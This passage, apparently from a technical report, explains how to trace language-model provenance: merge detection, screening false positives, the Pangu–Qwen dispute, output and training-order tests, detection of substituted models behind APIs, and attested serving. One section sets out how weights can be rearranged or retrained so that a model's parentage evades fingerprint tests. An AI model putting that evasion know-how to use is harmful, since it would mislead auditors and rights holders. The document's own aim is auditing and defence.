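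Monarch-7B's published recipe combines three models with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but labelled the result "ambiguous" instead of calling the model a merge. Adding a second parent always improves the fit a little, even for a model that isn't a merge, so the tool reports a merge only if the unexplained difference falls by at least 30%. For Monarch-7B it fell by 22%, partly because the merging method had randomly discarded some of the parents' changes.

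The estimates also depend on the list of candidates. When the list included AlphaMonarch-7B's direct parent, that parent got a share of 1.000. When the list included only more distant ancestors, one of its grandparents got 0.44, which reflects shared ancestry, not how the model was made. For WillowMed, a fit with Alder-7B, Alder-Clinic and Alder-Legal as candidates should give Alder-Clinic a share of nearly 1.

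### Screening 100,000 models

A test that works well on one suspected model can produce many false accusations when run on a whole site. Suppose Hugging Face screens 100,000 models with no declared parent, of which 5% are hidden derivatives. If the test detects 95% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, it will falsely accuse about 950 models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
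| 5,000 hidden derivatives | 4,750 | 250 |
| 95,000 unrelated models | 950 | 94,050 |

Of the 5,700 flagged models, 950 (one in six) are not hidden derivatives. If only 0.5% of the models were hidden derivatives, the test would flag 475 models correctly and 995 wrongly, so most flags would be wrong.

Testing more possible parents also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the 1% applies to each comparison and the site compares every model with 37 foundation models, an unrelated model has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

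Running a second test on the flagged models would reduce the 950 false findings to about 10 and keep about 4,510 of the true ones, if it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's. In practice, two tests of the same weights may share some errors.

The site could also require a much lower p-value, near 0.00001, to expect no more than about one false alarm among 95,000 unrelated models. A method that relies on reference models would need about 100,000 of them to reach that threshold, but a shuffling test with an exact formula can reach it easily.

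### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. Within days, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares two models using the four attention matrices in each layer, which control how a model relates different parts of a text. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each matrix's weights and plotted it across the layers. The correlations between the two models' curves ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7.

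They also checked models with known parents. Qwen1.5-MoE, which its developers made by converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, still had curves similar to its parent's. According to zhangxinyue (2025), HonestAGI also cited evidence outside the weights, a line in Huawei's code that reads "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). According to The Decoder, the lab had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend hardware. The Decoder also reports that the accusers' analysis had disappeared from GitHub but remained in the Wayback Machine. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that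 the lab acknowledged using other open-source code in line with the relevant standards.

The copyright notice is weak evidence, because a developer can reuse code without reusing weights. The correlation is stronger evidence, but the reference group was too small to show how unusual it was. Nine of the fourteen models that Yoon and colleagues list belong to the Qwen family, where correlations reached 0.9. Even if all ten other models in the twelve-model comparison had been independent of Qwen2.5-14B, the p-value could not have been below 1/11, or about 9%.

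Yoon and colleagues think the curves partly reflect a model's architecture, so two models with similar designs might have similar curves without sharing weights. The result justified an investigation but didn't prove that Huawei had copied Qwen.

According to *modelDNA*, no neutral party could rerun the analysis during the dispute. Yet both companies had published their weights, so an outsider could have run a more direct test. Ideally, the two sides would agree on the test, the reference models and the threshold before anyone sees the result. Huawei could also support its denial by letting an outsider inspect early checkpoints and training logs.

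The outcome was clearer in the Llama3-V case of June 2024, in which investigators showed that the model was substantially copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. But *modelDNA* points out that this investigation was also improvised by people who happened to have the skills and time. The tool's fingerprints and benchmark data are public, so either side in a future dispute can repeat its calculations.

### When someone rearranges the weights

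Someone who wants to hide a model's parentage can alter its weights without changing its answers. They can reorder the hidden units or, in some architectures, rescale them, for example by doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. These changes defeat some parentage scores but not others.

| Score | Units reordered | Units rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity at the same positions | Mostly lost | Changes, but still worked in tests |
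| Standard deviation of each matrix | Unchanged | Can change |
| Singular values | Unchanged | Fails |
| Unit pairs compared with the original order | Fails | Unchanged |
| Centred residual signature | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Agreement between outputs | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The centred signature is unaffected because each number in M is a sum over the hidden units. Reordering the units doesn't change the sum, and the doubling and halving cancel within each term. When Thakur and Khoury reordered the units in four public fine-tunes, cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal, while their own score changed by less than 10⁻⁷.

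Zhu and colleagues use a different test for models like Llama, whose hidden units each have two sets of incoming weights. They pair up the two models' units using one set, then again using the other. If the models are related, both sets give the same pairs, whatever order the units are in. The test doesn't give a mathematically guaranteed p-value, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were distributed as real p-values would be. It also works on models of different sizes, and they used it to identify which of Llama 3.1 8B's layers Meta had cut down to make the layers of Llama 3.2 3B.

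An evader can also keep training the model to make it look unrelated, but this may damage its performance. In one attack on small networks, Thakur and Khoury found that lowering the score to the level of unrelated models reduced performance by about 1.5%, and getting it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12%. Larger models and other attacks may give different results. *modelDNA* cites attacks that defeated fingerprints previously considered robust.

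These tricks make tests miss real descendants but don't make unrelated models look related. When a suspect may have tried to evade the test, a positive result is therefore still informative, but a negative result is much weaker evidence.

Running several tests also helps. For example, if two models' weights have low cosine similarity but a high score on a measure that ignores the order of units, someone may have rearranged the weights deliberately.

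### Testing through outputs

If the stranger offered WillowMed only through a web service, the developer couldn't compare weights. Identifying exactly which model a service uses is a separate problem, but three methods can look for signs of descent:

- Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the models' answers.
- Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look for traces of the order of the training data.
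- Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, look for traces of each fine-tuning dataset.

| Method | Access needed | Reported results | Finds direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, possible parents and unrelated models | 90–95% of findings correct; 80–90% of derivatives found | No |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Training data in its original order; the suspect's probabilities for that text | p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes | Yes, if the recorded order is genuine |
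| Ogawa and colleagues | Every model's probabilities for examples of every fine-tuning task | Correct parent for 74–84% of models with the training examples, 50–56% with similar examples | Yes |

**Comparing answers.** Nikolić and colleagues give two models the same prompts and calculate the share for which both choose the same next token:

```
agreement = (prompts with the same next token) / (all prompts)
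```

They then compare this share with how often the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. Suppose WillowMed agrees with Alder-7B on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 480. A standard two-proportion test gives *z* = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 6.3, for a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. The suspect must agree with the candidate significantly more often than with each of the ten controls, and the significance thresholds are stricter to allow for the number of comparisons.

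The p-value shows only that WillowMed is more similar to Alder-7B than to the controls. Similarity can have causes other than derivation, such as similar training data. Using more prompts makes the test sensitive enough to pick these up too, so it detects more derivatives but also produces more false positives.

| Prompts | Larger models: findings correct | Larger models: derivatives found | Smaller models: findings correct | Smaller models: derivatives found |
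|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With only four random controls, the share of correct findings fell to 55% for the larger models (1 to 4 billion parameters) and below 10% for the smaller, more varied ones (fewer than 1 billion). Tests of WillowMed should include other medical models as controls, because otherwise a shared medical vocabulary could be mistaken for descent. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test suspects who knew about the method and tried to evade it.

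Kuditipudi and colleagues test parentage using the order of the training data. Models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on, so the researchers measure how well the suspect model predicts the developer's training documents and correlate the results with the documents' positions in the training run. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model should show no correlation.

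The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 in tests on unmodified models, so the test needs many examples. For a correlation of 0.01, the test statistic is roughly 0.01 × √*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. This is 1 with 10,000 examples, which could easily happen by chance, and 10 with a million, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³. The test did not clearly detect some fine-tunes, but the three with the weakest evidence had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

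The hash comparison in *Lagged Coupling* had shown that two supposedly different versions of Pythia-2.8B contained the same weights, but not which label was wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues used the method to find, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that the version labelled as trained on deduplicated data had been trained on the data with duplicates.

Unlike a similarity score, this test can show which model descends from the other, because a model that existed before the developer shuffled the data can't contain traces of that order. But the record of the order has to be genuine. A dishonest accuser could sort documents by how well the suspect model predicts them and present the result as a training order. Publishing a commitment to the order before training would prevent this.

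The researchers also developed versions that need only text generated by the suspect model. One worked with 320 tokens from a very small model, but the developer had to retrain several copies of the last part of its own model. Another required no retraining but needed several hundred thousand tokens.

**Traces of fine-tuning.** Ogawa and colleagues try to reconstruct a whole family tree. For each dataset, they measure how much better model *m* predicts the examples than model *f* does, using the average log-probability per token. If *f* is the parent of *m*, there should be a large improvement on one dataset and little change on the others. Their score rewards this pattern:

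```
s(f → m) = largest change − max(second-largest change, |lowest change|)
```

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Alder-Clinic on discharge letters to make Alder-Letters. The changes might look like this:

| From → to | Clinic's questions | Discharge letters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-7B → Alder-Letters | +0.30 | +0.40 | 0.10 |
| Alder-Clinic → Alder-Letters | −0.02 | +0.38 | 0.36 |
| Alder-Letters → Alder-Clinic | +0.02 | −0.38 | −0.36 |

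The highest score correctly identifies Alder-Clinic as the parent. Reversing the direction gives a very different result (last row). Software then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

This method found the right parent for 74% of models when it used the actual training examples, and a simpler variant reached 84%. With similar examples that weren't in the training data, the figures fell to 56% and 50%. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in most of the trees. In the tests, the investigator knew the original model and all the fine-tuning tasks, no model was missing, and none was a merge. Few families on Hugging Face meet all these conditions.

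On the same trees, comparing weights recovered every parent-child link but not its direction, so an investigator who has the weights should use them. Ogawa and colleagues note that the earlier method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* can also infer direction from how often extreme values occur among the weights.

### Why weight tests can't detect distillation

Suppose the stranger had instead distilled Alder-Clinic into a student that started from new random weights. The student's hidden units would be in an unrelated order, so a weight test should correctly classify the two models as independent. In Thakur and Khoury's tests on small GPT-2 models, distilled students scored 0.002 on average, versus 0.003 for other independent models.

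An output test might show that the student answers like its teacher, but that wouldn't prove distillation. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real derivative. If the outputs match but the weights don't, the investigator needs other evidence, such as a record of the training data or logs of someone collecting the teacher's answers.

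The test based on training order could in principle help here, because a model's answers carry faint traces of the order of its training data. A student trained on enough of those answers might inherit some of the traces. But the reported results are for fine-tuned and averaged models, so it is unclear whether the traces would be strong enough to detect in a student.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that a developer adds to a model so that it can recognise the model later. It can be a pattern in the weights, a secret response to a particular prompt, or a statistical pattern in the text the model writes. Checking for a known signal can be easier than estimating similarity, but the developer has to add the signal before releasing the model, so it can't watermark the copies of Alder-7B that people have already downloaded.

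Watermarks also often disappear when people modify a model. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 review of watermarks for image classifiers, which found none that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite similar evidence that fine-tuning often destroys the watermarks of language models. If software adds the watermark only when it generates text, anyone with the weights can avoid the watermark by using different software.

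Merging and quantisation can weaken a watermark in the weights even without further training. Suppose the watermark raises certain weights by 0.01. Averaging the model equally with an unmarked one halves the increase to 0.005. If quantisation then rounds the weights to values 0.05 apart, only about one marked weight in ten will differ from what it would have been without the watermark.

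## Identifying the model behind an API

Suppose Alder-7B's developer also sells access to a larger closed model, Alder-Max. A hospital that uses Alder-Max sends text to the provider's API, an interface for other programs, and gets text back. It never receives the weights, so it can't hash them. Its only evidence of which model it is using is the model's name and answers, unless the provider's hardware can sign a report about what it runs.

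### Fixed names and aliases

The developer could offer Alder-Max under two names. The fixed name `alder-max-2026-05-04` would always refer to the same version, while the alias `alder-max-latest` would refer to the newest one. An audit report should cite the fixed name, but providers differ in what they promise about fixed names.

Anthropic makes the clearest promise, stating in *Model IDs and versioning* that it never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Since the 4.6 generation, these IDs have had no date, so `claude-opus-5` is a fixed name even though it looks like an alias, while `claude-opus-4-5`, from the generation before 4.6, is an alias.

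Anthropic's promise to keep a model's weights fixed doesn't cover the software around the model. Anthropic may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each token. It says these changes occasionally affect behaviour slightly. Fixed weights presumably rule out quantising the model later, but Anthropic doesn't mention the precision of the calculations.

OpenAI gives its snapshots dated names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and its *Backward compatibility* tells developers to expect changes in behaviour between snapshots. It also has aliases such as `chat-latest`, and its *Changelog* says the snapshot behind that alias "will be regularly updated".

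Google says only that stable models "usually don't change". It gave `gemini-3.5-flash` as an example of a stable name. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was routing requests for that name to `gemini-3.6-flash`, and requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks, and the changelog contains no earlier warning. A hospital that had specified `gemini-3.7-flash` would have started getting answers from a different model.

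| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed name | `claude-opus-5` | `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | `gemini-3.5-flash`, until Google rerouted it |
| Alias | `claude-opus-4-5` | `chat-latest` | `gemini-flash-latest` |
| Minimum notice before retirement | 60 days | Six months; three for specialised models; as little as two weeks for previews | Two weeks for previews; no stated minimum for stable models |
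| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a newer model |

A useful citation includes the model's name, the date of the test, the platform, the settings and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text). The platform matters because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. The hospital should also save the model's full answers to a fixed set of prompts, since it may need them for comparison after the model is retired.

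### When a model retires

Outsiders can't repeat a test once the provider retires the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, though the company doesn't say whether either applied here. On its cloud platform, Google announces a stable model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version. It blocks new access a month before the retirement date, so an auditor hired in that month might be unable to test the model at all.

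In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how applications cope with model retirements. He searched GitHub for code changes that mentioned retired models from the three companies and found 22,555 changes in 17,703 repositories. He matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. Two people checked a sample of 300 and found that only 62% were genuine moves away from a retired model, so Kim adjusted his estimates.

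An estimated 82% of moves came after the shutdown date. The checkers classed only 40% of these late moves, or about a third of all moves, as repairs to a working product. Another 45% were planned changes that mentioned no fault, and most of the rest were cleanup. Kim's summary therefore goes too far in describing the applications that moved late as already failing.

Many failures were obvious because the API returned an error. Others were silent. For example, an app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. About 8% of genuine moves to a new model involved a silent failure. Sometimes changing the model name wasn't enough, because the new model rejected the old settings.

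Developers seem to move on time more often when they get longer notice. About 13% of moves from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, were late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days. But 97% were late for one OpenAI preview model with six months' notice, so other factors must matter too. Kim also suggests that developers planned ahead for the Assistants API because leaving it meant rewriting code.

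Fixed version names caused few of the problems. Developers blamed a fixed name in 6 of 118 genuine moves (5%), which Kim treats as a minimum. He doesn't report how many applications used fixed names. Using an alias often wouldn't have helped, since OpenAI is retiring the alias `gpt-5` and the fixed name `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on the same day.

### What preserved weights offer an auditor

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of retired models long term and says it hopes to make past models available again "at some point". It also interviews models before retirement and keeps the transcripts.

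Preserving a model's weights lets Anthropic, or an investigator with legal powers, rerun an old test. An outside auditor gains much less, because they can't run the weights or check that they still exist. If Anthropic reopened a model in 2030, the auditor could compare its answers with saved ones, but small differences might come from new serving software. Anthropic's retirement table doesn't include hashes that could show the preserved files are the originals.

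### Comparing answers with a reference

A provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes two obvious substitutes, a smaller model from the same family and a quantised copy of the advertised model. An auditor can check for substitution by sending prompts to the service and comparing the answers with those from a reference copy of the advertised model.

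The number of prompts depends on how often a substitute gives itself away. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses this formula:

```
m = ln(1/δ) / (ε · q)
```

Here *m* is the number of prompts, δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, and *q* is the chance that one of the substitute's answers reveals the substitution. Suppose Alder-Max's provider diverts 10% of requests and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing this. If half of the substitute's answers are revealing, the auditor needs 3.0 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 60 prompts. If only 5% are revealing, the auditor needs 600, and the test may not work at all, because answers from the genuine model can look suspicious about as often.

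Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for services that claim to run an open model. The auditor runs the real model locally and calculates how surprising each answer is:

```
z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)
```

For each token, *sₜ* is the negative logarithm of its probability under the real model, and *Hₜ* and *σₜ²* are the mean and variance of *sₜ* for tokens the model generates itself. If an answer's *sₜ* values add up to 64, and the model's own answers would average 50 with a standard deviation of 4, the answer scores (64 − 50) / 4 = 3.5.

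Honest providers also use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Changing a setting tends to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces a few very unusual answers. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it flags a service if more than 7 of 200 score above 3.

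The researchers collected 143,955 answers, including some from 26 services they had classed as honest after reading the documentation and running a short check. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every one of these services. To measure detection, the researchers created mixtures in which 10% of the answers came from a substitute. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B with answers of up to 400 tokens:

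| Substitute | Detected with 100 requests | With 200 | With 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same substitute, so how a provider runs a model can determine whether the test works. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The mixtures were artificial, so the results can't show how often real providers substitute models.

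An older method ranks each answer from the service among answers to the same prompt from a local copy of the model. If both sets of answers come from the same model, every rank is equally likely. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced this test and tried it on three public APIs. Mei and colleagues adjusted it to tolerate the same range of honest settings as their own test, and the adjusted version never detected 10% substitution with 200 short answers. The test's inventors might get better results if they adjusted it themselves.

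Outsiders can't run either test on Alder-Max because both require the weights. *KBF* (2026) instead uses the developer's official API as the reference. Its questions cover facts at the limit of what the model can recall, because most models can answer questions about common facts, and even the reference answers very obscure questions inconsistently. The method caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. The method can expose a dishonest reseller of Alder-Max, but not a change made by the developer, because the reference would change too.

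### Quantised copies and false accusations

Quantisation is hard to detect because rounding changes most answers very little. Mei and colleagues count some quantised copies as honest settings that their test should tolerate. All eight of the 4-bit services they tried usually passed on short answers. On long answers, the three running Qwen were never flagged, while the five running Gemma, a Google model, were flagged in 2% to 53% of audits. Most of those five also ignored the requested temperature, so quantisation may not be the cause. The only Gemma service with no known peculiarity besides quantisation was flagged in 13.5% of audits.

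*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* detected a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen model, but found that detection depended on the prompts and the model. An auditor who finds no difference should therefore not report that the service runs at full precision.

Tests can also flag honest providers. One service openly adds its own system prompt, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) reports the same problem with other text-based tests, and instead compares which tools a model chooses for a task. A flag is a good reason to ask the provider about its system prompt and settings before accusing it of fraud. The hospital may want to know about an added system prompt anyway, since the prompt can change medical answers.

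A provider that cooperates can make checking easier. *TOPLOC* (2025) records short hashes of intermediate calculations while the model answers. A third party with the weights can repeat the calculations and check which model, precision and prompt were used. If the weights are secret, the developer would have to trust that third party.

### Attested serving

Chips that can attest a training run can also attest a running service, in a process called remote attestation. For Alder-Max it would work like this:

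1. The chip loads the serving software into protected memory and hashes it. This hash is the measurement.
2. The serving software loads the weights and hashes them.
3. The hospital, as verifier, sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the weight hash and the random number, which proves that the report is new.
5. The hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and confirms that the maker hasn't revoked them.
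6. It compares both hashes with its policy, a list of the software and weights it accepts. If either is missing from the list, it sends no patient data.

The chip can't identify the weights, so the second step depends on trustworthy software. In *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), the serving software is open source, so anyone can check that it hashes the weights it actually uses. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the software hashes the weights only once, at start-up, and reuses that hash for every answer.

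A dishonest provider could keep one attested server for inspections and send the hospital's requests to another, so each answer needs its own evidence. *KNOX* (2026) produces a record that links each answer to the weight hash, the input and the hardware.

Attested serving is as vulnerable to stolen signing keys as attested training. Imamura cites a physical attack that extracts the keys from current chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. He recommends running the hardware at a neutral third party, such as a cloud company, so that nobody with a reason to cheat has physical access to it.

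### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that uses attestation to protect a developer's weights. If the hospital wanted to run Alder-Max on its own servers, the developer could send it the weights in encrypted form. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the serving software allowed to use them. A key service checks the hospital's attestation report and releases the decryption key only if the report matches the manifest. The server must then renew its permission regularly or stop and erase the key.

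The public demonstration is much more limited. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by an OPAQUE executive, describes a run in which the program released a key for approved software and withheld it after one measurement changed. The attestation evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder. The program loaded no weights and used no protected hardware.

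Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks for GPUs. The tests show that the program follows its own rules. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but users can't confirm this with the public demonstration.

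A released key would show the hospital that approved software could open the weights named in the manifest, but not that the software is safe or that every answer comes from those weights.

### Linking a safety test to the deployed model

A developer can keep Alder-Max's weights secret and still let outsiders check that the tested model is the deployed one:

1. Before the test, the developer publishes the hash of the weights in a transparency log. The weights are far too large for anyone to guess them from the hash.
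2. An evaluation program on attested hardware hashes the weights, runs the safety test and puts both the hash and the score in a signed report.
3. The deployed server attests the hash of the weights it has loaded.
4. The hospital checks that all three hashes match.

This would expose a developer that tested the 16-bit model and deployed a 4-bit copy. The weight hash doesn't cover the system prompt or safety filters, so the developer should publish hashes of those too and include them in both reports. Otherwise the developer could test the model with a strict filter and deploy it without one.

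Imamura points out that a developer could also run many tests and publish only the best result. The hospital or a regulator should therefore choose the test and its settings in advance. His design covers language models, but his prototype checks only Python code.

A developer without attested hardware can still publish the hash and let an evaluator compute it independently during the test. The hospital would then have to trust the developer's claim that the tested weights are in use, unless an inspector could hash the files on the live servers.
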